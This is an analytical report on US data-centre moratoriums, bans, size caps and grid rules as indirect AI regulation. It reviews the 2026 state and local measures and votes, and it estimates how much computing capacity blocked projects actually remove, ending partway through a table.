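# Limits on data-centre capacity as indirect AI regulation: what they achieve and what they leave out

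## Why would a limit on data centres count as AI regulation?

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) create their systems in data centres and run them there for users. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. New York had by then become the first state to impose a pause, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). It lists the most common worries in polls as environmental damage, cost and not wanting a data centre nearby.

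Some campaigners and legislators want limits on data centres to restrain AI, as well as to bring cleaner air and lower bills. They reason that a council can restrain AI by refusing to allow the buildings that house its computing power. The term "capacity limit" covers any public measure that restricts the building, size or power supply of data centres. A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or construction, while a ban has no end date.

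### Chips, power and cooling

Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI systems. Analysts measure it in chips, in arithmetic operations (each one a FLOP) or, indirectly, in electricity. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a standard unit made by Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 AI chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, and large machines outside the building release it.

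Electricity is therefore the usual measure of a site's size, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two ratios for converting power into a number of chips. Because of cooling and other overheads, a site needs 1.2 to 1.4 watts at peak for every watt that reaches the computers. Each watt that an AI chip draws then requires about 1.74 watts of computer power in total, which includes the other processors, memory and networking gear around it. At the higher overhead, a 100 MW site delivers about 71 MW to its computers, enough for about 41,000 AI chips if each draws one kilowatt (a round figure, for illustration). Capping the site at 50 MW would halve that number, though the owner could recover some of the lost computing capacity by using more efficient chips.

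Individual AI sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

Training and inference are two of the three activities that use this capacity. Training is the computation that produces an AI model. For a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), it takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ostrovsky calculates that everyone on Earth, each doing one operation a second, would need about 400 million years to do that many. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. One chatbot answer takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, so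 a training run takes as many operations as a trillion answers. But ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users by June 2026, so inference also takes a lot of computation in total.

Experiment compute, which developers use to try out methods before the final training run, is larger than most outsiders expect. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final training runs accounted for about a tenth. The share was 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. Inference uses even more compute than experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and all research and training. A data centre that a council refuses could have served any of these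 activities, and the company decides which of them to cut.

### Direct rules and proxies

Direct rules give those who develop, sell or use AI systems legal duties, such as testing a model before its release. Proxy regulation restricts one thing to affect another. For example, governments limit nuclear weapons by controlling the rare materials needed to make them.

In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the group Public Knowledge, compares data centres with weapons programmes and thinks the comparison counts against data-centre moratoriums. She calls them a "double-bank shot" because the state regulates buildings to constrain compute, and constrains compute to pause what AI can do. Weapons programmes depend on scarce inputs. Data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, and she considers only the most advanced chips a good candidate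 for control. A moratorium would also affect services other than AI. Purser puts AI at about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025, with streaming, shopping and banking among the rest.

Motive seems the wrong test of whether a limit on data centres counts as AI regulation. Purser points out that Denver's moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders cited in support of a national one, arose from worries about land and electricity. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centres "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself", but this is a proxy in another sense, a visible target for protest. If such limits regulate AI at all, they do so through their effects, and a limit adopted to protect a town's water removes as much compute as an identical limit adopted out of fear of AI.

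### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI progress and AI use need compute.
2. Compute on this scale needs large, visible buildings that require permits.
3. Local governments can refuse those buildings.
4. Refusals therefore restrain AI.
5. Restraint is worth having while direct rules on AI are weak or absent.

Few people dispute that AI needs compute, but it is unclear how much a given loss of compute would slow progress, because developers also find ways to get more out of the same chips. Ostrovsky reports that these savings have so far come with bigger models and more customers, so total demand for compute keeps rising. But this happened during years of fast-growing supply, so it is weak evidence of what developers would do in a shortage. Supporting the premise requires estimates of how much progress depends on hardware and how much on ideas.

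Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's analysts find them on satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and adjacent electrical substations. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, and found almost exactly that figure in a permit document. Permits also give officials leverage, because a data centre normally needs permission to build and, since backup generators usually burn diesel, an air-quality permit. Smaller sites are easier to miss. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%, and it warns that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The effect of a limit therefore depends heavily on the size at which it begins to apply, and on how well developers can manage with buildings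 below that size.

Whether a local government can legally refuse a data centre depends on the state. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a menu of options from a research group critical of the industry, starts with ordinances that ban or pause construction, but warns that not every option will be feasible everywhere. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) advises local elected officials to push for a ban first and to pass a moratorium if they need time.

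Higher levels of government can take away the power to limit data centres, which lawyers call preemption. A West Virginia law already forbids counties and municipalities to limit them "in any way", as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports. The federal government could try the same, with gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents, according to a Bloomberg Law article summarised by the law firm Bracewell (2026). Some officials also want data centres built. Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project despite local protests. The premise that limits on data centres regulate AI therefore depends on the terms of the limits adopted and on whether they survive.

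The inference from refusing data centres to restraining AI is the most important step in the argument and the one the earlier premises support least. A refusal stops one project in one place. It restrains AI only if the developer does not build the same capacity elsewhere, in the next county or abroad, and only if the companies whose AI is at issue are among those left short of capacity. Distance is a small obstacle to building elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a chatbot needs around ten seconds to write a long answer. We can tell how much restraint remains only from records of where blocked projects went and who got the remaining capacity.

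The last premise combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim, that direct rules are weak, has some support. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes attempts by the White House and congressional Republicans to stop states from regulating AI. The value judgement is that the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks. That depends on which harms grow with compute and on what governments would do in the meantime, which Purser raises by asking, "What do you plan to do with the time you've bought?"

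### The advocates' case

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, would answer Purser by writing the missing laws. On 25 March 2026 they announced a bill to halt new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, says the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez blamed surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills on "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI".

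The announcement also refers to a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The bill would instead limit the laboratories' data centres, which officials can see and already license.

The AI Now Institute gives practical reasons for acting nationally in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. A data centre that joins the grid in one town can raise bills across the whole service region. Developers who meet resistance sometimes move to a neighbouring district with weaker protections, as happened when a project opposed in Memphis moved across the state line. A pause with an end date would give states, local governments and utility commissions time to write rules that apply widely. Nearly all of these reasons concern what data centres do to the people around them. The institute makes the link to AI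 itself in *AI Regulation*, where it says that AI regulation "goes hand in hand" with regulation of data centres, so that whatever gets built does not serve harmful technology.

Others argue that limits provide bargaining power. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says a moratorium "isn't the end goal" but "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control over AI. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* gives a plainer version of the argument: opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing its model Claude, but they can object to a building at a city-council meeting. Both arguments could hold even if the limits removed very little compute, provided that companies found them burdensome enough to bargain over.

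### Would AI companies simply pay more?

The idea is older than the present wave of moratoriums. On 9 June 2024, a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, asked whether there was any work on using NIMBYism, the "not in my backyard" opposition that blocks so much new housing, to restrict the number of data centres and so govern AI (freedomandutility, 2024, *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*).

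The question drew two replies. In one, the user GoodHorse413 called the idea "rather silly", arguing that demand for data centres is very high, so under tighter land-use rules "AI companies would just pay more". GoodHorse413 compared this to housing, where scarcity drives out the poor but not the rich, and said that using zoning to keep AI companies out of data centres would be like using it to make Elon Musk homeless. The user added that companies could build elsewhere, since location matters less for data centres than for homes, and that almost any large building could serve as one.

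The remark about large buildings is out of date, because cabinets that draw 100 kilowatts each need a substation and liquid cooling, which a warehouse doesn't have. The point about location is consistent with the figures on signal times.

The objection is strong on price. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of computer power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion buys servers and networks and $12 billion pays for the facility, land and utility works. If local resistance raised that $12 billion by half, the total would rise by about 16%, which is unlikely to deter a company already willing to spend $38 billion. A ban works differently, because no payment to the landowner makes a forbidden building legal. If enough places refuse, total capacity falls and some buyers go without, most likely those who can't match the highest bids. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably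 used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is a good deal more they could get by outbidding others. GoodHorse413's reply is therefore a better argument against the claim that limits would slow the frontier companies than against the claim that they would reduce compute overall.

### Slower, safer, or a substitute

Arguments about data-centre limits often mix three claims that each need their own evidence: that the limits slow AI, that they make AI safer, and that they can replace direct rules.

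Showing that limits on data centres slow AI requires estimating how much compute is still lost after construction moves elsewhere, and how much progress that compute would have brought.

The effect of a delay on safety depends on whether anyone uses the extra time, who catches up in the meantime, and whether the harm comes from future models or from those already running. A direct rule could make a model safer with little delay, for instance by requiring its developer to fix a fault before release.

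The boldest claim is that limits can replace direct rules, and few of the prominent advocates make it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift their moratorium once safeguards exist, and AI Now wants both limits and direct rules. Critics still attack the claim. The bill's sponsors could agree with Purser that "a pause is not a substitute for actual AI governance", but she also doubts that a moratorium would achieve even its narrowest goal, and there they disagree. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), a reply to the magazine's own case for a moratorium, accepts that successful moratoriums would curb digital growth by depriving it of energy, but calls them a "tempting shortcut" that will not produce democratic oversight.

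A subtler worry is that limits could displace direct rules without anyone having chosen them as a replacement. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) applaud the public debate over data centres. But in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they fear that a focus on the buildings obscures AI's larger effects on people's lives, above all the concentration of power in the companies that make it.

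## What limits have been adopted, and what exactly do they restrict?

American governments have adopted at least six kinds of limit on data centres, which work through land, electricity or money. Towns, cities and counties hold most of the power over land use. States and their utility regulators control connections to the grid, and state and local governments can both grant tax breaks. Each kind of limit applies only when a developer takes a particular step, such as applying for a permit, and often only to projects above a certain size.

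### Zoning and moratoriums

A zoning code lists what owners may build in each part of a town. Where data centres are a "by-right" use, a developer whose plans meet the code gets a permit without a political decision. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* describes two ways local governments have taken that right away. Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia, among others, moved data centres to special or conditional permits, which require site assessments, noise studies and public hearings. Warrenton, also in Virginia, removed them from its permitted uses, which effectively bans them from certain areas.

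Such rules apply when someone asks to build or rezone. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* adds that local governments can also forbid the expansion of existing data centres. Where they can't ban new data centres outright, they can set conditions and reject applications that don't meet them.

A moratorium stops development earlier, because officials no longer accept or process applications. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data centre. Moratoriums predate the AI boom. Moratorium Nation, a dataset of these measures, lists a handful in Washington State in 2018, aimed at cryptocurrency mining, then almost none until a sharp rise in 2025. Most moratoriums last six to twelve months.

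Officials who pause data-centre construction usually say they want time to collect information and write rules about siting. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) draws on 17 published guides that could help these officials, from bodies as varied as the Sierra Club and the Urban Land Institute. A town that pauses construction to write a noise rule will probably lift the pause once it has the rule, whatever has happened in AI by then.

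### Size caps

Some limits apply only to data centres above a certain size, usually measured in megawatts. A proposed Ohio ballot initiative would ban data centres of more than 25 MW statewide, according to Ballotpedia News' *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* reports that Pennsylvania legislators have considered a three-year halt on data centres above the same size. Based on Epoch AI's ratios, a 25 MW site could run about 10,000 AI chips drawing one kilowatt each.

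A developer might respond to a capacity limit by dividing one large site into several small ones. On 15 December 2026, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a 25 MW limit that would prohibit multiple data centres whose combined demand reaches the limit, as well as single large ones, as McCauley explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

Limits can also be set by area rather than megawatts. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium that would apply to data centres of 2,500 square feet or more, including access roads and parking. The town's elected board first proposed a threshold of 25,000 square feet, then lowered it in November. At the lower threshold, the moratorium would cover far more than the giant sites that train frontier models.

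### Voter approval, grid rules and tax breaks

A few places let voters decide. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, about 66% of votes cast backed a rule that the city must get voters' approval before it grants a developer tax incentives of $10 million or more, according to Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026). Residents proposed the rule after opposing a $15 billion campus that Vantage Data Centers was developing with OpenAI and Oracle. The rule applies only to tax incentives, so a developer who asks for less than $10 million needs no vote.

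Grid rules come from states, utility commissions and utilities. Some states use large-load tariffs, which are special rates and requirements that make big users pay for the grid equipment built to serve them, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information and accept curtailment (cuts to their power), according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Pennsylvania goes further, requiring data centres to fund their own energy infrastructure and obtain local consent before the state will issue permits, as the law firm McGuireWoods explains in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

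Withdrawing a tax break also raises costs without forbidding anything. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, plans to seek repeal of the state's sales-tax exemption for large data centres. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*, repeal could raise the cost of chips as well as building materials. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt site contains $26 billion of servers and networks. An illustrative 6% sales tax on that equipment would add about $1.6 billion, or 4% of the site's total cost. A company might well choose another state to avoid the tax, but it would be unlikely to cancel the project.

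### New York's statewide pause

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, directing the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop work on discretionary permits (those officials may grant or refuse) for building or expanding any data centre that can draw 50 MW or more. These include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

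The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and surrounding communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

The order does not pause data centres below 50 MW, and it exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the exemption covers Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium, so at least one body devoted to AI can keep building. Applications that the environmental department had declared complete before 14 July can also proceed, as can projects of any size that need only local approvals.

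The legislature had passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centres of 20 MW or more. The Act would also impose renewable-energy and labour duties on sites of 5 MW or more. Unlike the order, it exempts projects on which construction had begun. Hochul did not sign it, and Hodgson Russ expects a veto by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*).

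The order cites nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests waiting for grid connections in New York as of May 2026. The state is holding back less capacity than that, because developers often request power for sites they never build. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that New York has not been among the most active markets for very large data centres.

### Texas and Maine

Three weeks later, on 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. The audit must be complete "before any data center project moves forward", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order went to the state's utility commission and to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* reports that the audit must cover tax incentives, water,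 ownership, effects on communities and each site's reliance on the grid. The order does not affect data centres already in operation.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether to call the Texas measure a moratorium. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* calls it a moratorium pending an audit, while Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) calls it a pause in approvals. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told state legislators that Texas had no moratorium and that communities still needed protection. For developers who depend on the grid, the audit works as a moratorium while it lasts. But the penalty for failing it is denial of a grid connection, so a site that generates all its own power seems able to proceed.

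Abbott then lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers". Two days later, Hinojosa said again that new projects should stop until the state has laws to protect residents (Reuters, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*, 2026). Her conditions include skilled union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). She wants the moratorium to last until the legislature meets in January (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026).

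Those laws will need Republican votes to pass, because Democrats won the Texas House but not the state Senate. Some Republicans may vote for them. E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar* describes rural Republicans who sided with Democrats in favour of moratoriums, against colleagues from cities and suburbs.

Maine's legislature backed a statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Georgia matters more for computing capacity because it is, by Ruddock's account, a major centre of new construction.

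### The votes of 2026

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. That total combines binding bans with symbolic statements and counts the defeat of a pro-development measure as a vote for limits. The breakdown below uses figures from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Subject of the vote | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
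| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
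| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Only 20 of the 41 contests ended in a ban or pause on data centres, and 12 of those were partial bans, some of which had narrow exceptions while others applied only to large sites. Nine had no legal force. The exception is Harwood, in the last row, where residents rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centres and other developments.

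The two voter-approval rules have different triggers. Grove City, Ohio, requires a vote for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one if a project on a single former industrial site would cost more than $450 million.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, four of them over parcels of land in one town, Wilmington. Ruddock credits much of the result to Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how one-sided opinion is nationally. Opposition is still broad, however. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026) reports a March Gallup poll in which seven in ten people opposed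 building AI data centres in their area.

On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, instead let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm is already building, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). One ordinance allows up to $50 billion for equipment and the other up to $5 billion for land. McCauley stresses that this was not a direct vote on whether to build. With both ordinances approved, voters have favoured limits in 46 of the year's 49 contests.

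### How many places have a limit?

Published totals for August 2026 alone range from 76 to more than 530. The National League of Cities counted 76 cities, counties and towns that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) warns that the true number is probably higher. The figure of more than 530 comes from the news outlet Heatmap, and Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites it as a count of local laws that ban or restrict data centres. That definition could include rules about noise or distance from houses, and one county could be counted more than once.

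Other tallies count only bans and moratoriums. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports more than 300 since 2023, nearly all from 2026. The data vendor GatherGov counts 295 places that adopted a moratorium, including some that later renewed it.

*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026), from October, probably gives the best current figure, because it is the most recent and counts only towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban. The number in force today could be lower, because a six-month moratorium from early 2026 has lapsed unless the council renewed it. In May, Deseret News (2026) reported only four permanent bans.

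Local governments have continued to pursue limits since the election. Edmond's council voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its moratorium to 30 June 2027, and Greenwood reports that Memphis, which already had a pause, is working on permanent rules. Bans and moratoriums have also spread in San Diego County, though *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) quotes a political scientist who doubts how far local action can go.

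None of these totals measures computing power. A ban in a village with no suitable land counts as much as one in a county where a developer plans a gigawatt of capacity. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, more than 300 local data-centre bans have delayed only three US projects.

### Existing sites, current projects and the work of the computers

Most of these limits apply to future buildings. New York's order affects the state's more than 130 operating data centres only if they expand to or beyond the threshold and need a state permit to do so. CRE Daily treats a Wisconsin proposal to curb the operation of existing large sites as an outlier. Projects under way are often exempt too, if they have a completed application in New York or, under the legislature's Act, have started construction.

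Companies keep all the computing power they have and much of what they are building, so a limit adopted today reduces only the capacity that would have opened later. This limits how quickly any of the measures could affect AI.

The measures also depend very little on what the computers are used for. Their thresholds are set in megawatts, acres, square feet, gallons or dollars. New York's order covers equipment for storing, processing, distributing or managing data, which includes computers that keep a bank's records as well as those that train a frontier model. Its exemptions do depend on use, but they separate hospitals and universities from other owners without separating safe AI systems from dangerous ones. The Texas audit has a long list of questions, but they too are about the site and its owner.

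An owner with an approved building can therefore switch it from film streaming to AI training without triggering any of these limits. Replacing old chips with better ones that use the same power would not trigger a megawatt cap either. The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose is different because it names AI data centres.

### Legal weak points

Local governments have only the powers that their states give them, which can be few. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May. Developers sued, and within weeks the county replaced it with a checklist for large developments, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. Keith Wright, who heads the government of Angelina County, also in Texas, told residents, "We have no authority to do a moratorium". Governor Abbott's plan for data centres, published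 in June, did not propose giving counties this authority, as The Texas Tribune (2026) noted.

West Virginia has gone further and forbidden local limits by statute. Other states may not follow. Christian Britschgi, who covers land use and favours more building, writes in Reason that state legislatures have often overridden local resistance to housing. He doubts they will do the same for data centres, because governors now back restrictions too. The November results support his view, at least in Texas, Georgia and Maine.

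Time limits are another weakness. California lets cities adopt an urgent moratorium for 45 days and extend it to roughly two years while they write new rules. GatherGov finds that many moratoriums have begun to look like permanent bans. If a council keeps renewing its pause without drafting any rules, a landowner could argue in court that it has exceeded its legal powers. New York's pause is open-ended because it depends on a study, but a governor can revoke an executive order at any time without asking the legislature.

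A day after Hochul signed New York's order, President Trump demanded that the state reverse course, and she refused within hours, according to *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (Stan, 2026). Britschgi thinks federal intervention is more plausible than state preemption and cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, in which Congress overrode some local zoning rules. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026), an opinion article from the week after the election, argues that the president can already fight the bans without a new law.

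However, a president needs an act of Congress to override a state's permit rules, so Overcash's argument depends on whether courts would read existing acts broadly enough to give him that power. A new law modelled on the 1996 Act would be a more secure basis, but it would cover only refusals to let companies build, so it would not require a state to restore a sales-tax exemption or a town to issue bonds.

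## How much capacity do the limits remove once projects move elsewhere?

Opponents of data centres blocked or delayed about $286 billion of American projects between January 2025 and March 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the first quarter of 2026 at about $130 billion, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the same research firm's total for 2025 as $156 billion. Much of this total does not represent lost capacity, because some of the projects would have failed without any opposition, some moved to another site, and others are only late.

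### What the tallies count

Delayed projects made up most of the first total that Data Center Watch published. Its report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers the period to March 2025 and lists $18 billion of blocked projects separately from $46 billion of delayed ones. The firm's later headline figures combine the two.

A few huge projects can also change the totals substantially. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 projects accounted for some $96 billion, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom*. That is more than 60% of the figure for the whole year. Those projects averaged $4.8 billion each, while the 75 or more projects of early 2026 averaged about $1.7 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 over those three months, so opponents seem to be reaching ordinary projects as well as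 giant ones.

Data Center Watch counts 75 projects that local opposition disrupted in one quarter, while Tom's Hardware attributes only three to local bans. The larger count presumably also includes lawsuits and refused rezonings, which would explain the gap. Fights over single projects seem to have blocked much more than standing bans and moratoriums did. On a stricter count that includes only cancellations, the news outlet Heatmap found at least 25 in 2025, up from two in 2023, according to MSCI's *Can US Utilities Meet AI's Need for Speed?*.

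A project's announced price is a poor guide to its computing power, because it may or may not include the chips. At Epoch AI's prices, $130 billion buys about 3.4 GW of computer power with servers and networks included, and nearly 11 GW without them.

### Tracing the 38 GW

The investment research firm Bernstein publishes a monthly tracker that measures planned projects in gigawatts. In the first edition, Dillard, Leslie and colleagues (2026, in *US Industrials & Tech*) put the North American pipeline at 295 GW in April 2026. They classed 32 GW of it, or 11%, as "stranded" and blamed the rise in local opposition.

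Secondary accounts have since repeated a higher figure of 38 GW, some treating it as American and others as global. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) takes the figure from Bernstein's June data and describes the stranded capacity as North American but the 338 GW pipeline as global. Both figures are probably North American. The North American pipeline had grown by 30 GW in March and 14 GW in April, so it could easily have gone from 295 GW to 338 GW by June, and 11% of 338 GW is about 37 GW.

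Some of the confusion may come from a different Bernstein measure, an estimate that 35–40% of announced capacity worldwide is at risk of delay or cancellation. The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027* attributes that risk to grid connections, transformers and liquid-cooling equipment, and does not list local opposition as a cause.

Live in the Future also says that stranded capacity grew from about 26 GW to 38 GW in a year. But Bernstein's monthly series rises from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 21.2 GW in December, according to a Chinese summary of the report by Dillard (2026), *数据中心项目管道*. The article seems to have reached 26 GW by applying last year's stranded share (7–9%) to this year's much larger pipeline. Opposition has therefore grown far faster than the article suggests.

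The article's comparison with existing data centres errs in the other direction, because it sets the 38 GW against an American fleet of only 15 GW. Data Centre Magazine (2026) puts operating capacity in the Americas at 43.4 GW, with 93.6% of it, or about 41 GW, in the United States. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts grid demand from American data centres, including cryptocurrency miners, at about 64 GW in 2025. On these figures, opponents have stranded somewhat less capacity than the country already runs, not two and a half times as much. Meanwhile, North American capacity under construction rose from 21 GW to 59 GW in the year to April 2026, a bigger increase than that in stranded capacity.

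### From blocked capacity to lost capacity

Three quantities determine how much computing capacity opposition removes for good:

capacity lost = B × p × (1 − r)

B is the blocked capacity, p is the share of it that developers would otherwise have built, and r is the share of those real projects that they or their competitors build elsewhere.

p is well below 1 because announcing a data centre costs developers little. Texas regulators reported about 1,800 proposed projects waiting for grid connections, with a combined demand of 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that demand. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that when the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, only 28 answered. London Economics International (2025) had already found that forecasts of data centres' electricity demand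 are inherently biased because of the way developers do business.

Some of the excess consists of duplicates. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) notes that some Texas applicants are weighing several sites. If a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and applies in four counties, the pipeline grows by 2 GW. If three counties refuse and the fourth approves, a tally of blocked projects can show 1.5 GW, even though the developer builds all the capacity it wanted.

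Bernstein screened 8,858 North American projects totalling 586 GW and judged 199 GW, or 34%, credible, according to *美国近70%的数据中心计划是造假？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Bernstein expected about a quarter of the merely announced capacity to open. It rated the plans of big cloud companies and established data-centre landlords much more credible than those of other developers. The other developers planned 308 GW, of which it expected only 33 GW to open. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic and predicts that 50–60% of planned capacity will come online, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026).

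Blocked projects may not be typical, however. Neighbours usually learn of a plan when a developer files for a permit or rezoning, and a developer who has got that far is more likely to be serious, which would raise p. But independent developers, to whom Bernstein gives poor odds, caused more than half of April's increase in stranded capacity, which would lower p.

For example, if B is 38 GW, p is 0.3 and r is 0.8, developers would have built 11.4 GW without opposition. They build 9.1 GW of that elsewhere, later than planned, and the remaining 2.3 GW never opens. SynMax Intelligence, which monitors American building sites by satellite, expects 16 to 18 GW to become usable in 2026, 观察者网 reports. At that pace, the permanent loss in this example equals about seven weeks of construction.

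The estimates above give some support for p = 0.3, but r = 0.8 is a guess. The table shows how much capacity the limits remove under other assumptions, with B still at 38 GW.

| Share that developers would have built (p) | Half rebuilt elsewhere (r = 0.5) | 80% rebuilt (r = 0.8) | 95% rebuilt (r = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, close to Bernstein's figure for weaker developers | 1.9 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.2 GW |
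| 0.3 | 5.7 GW | 2.3 GW | 0.6 GW |
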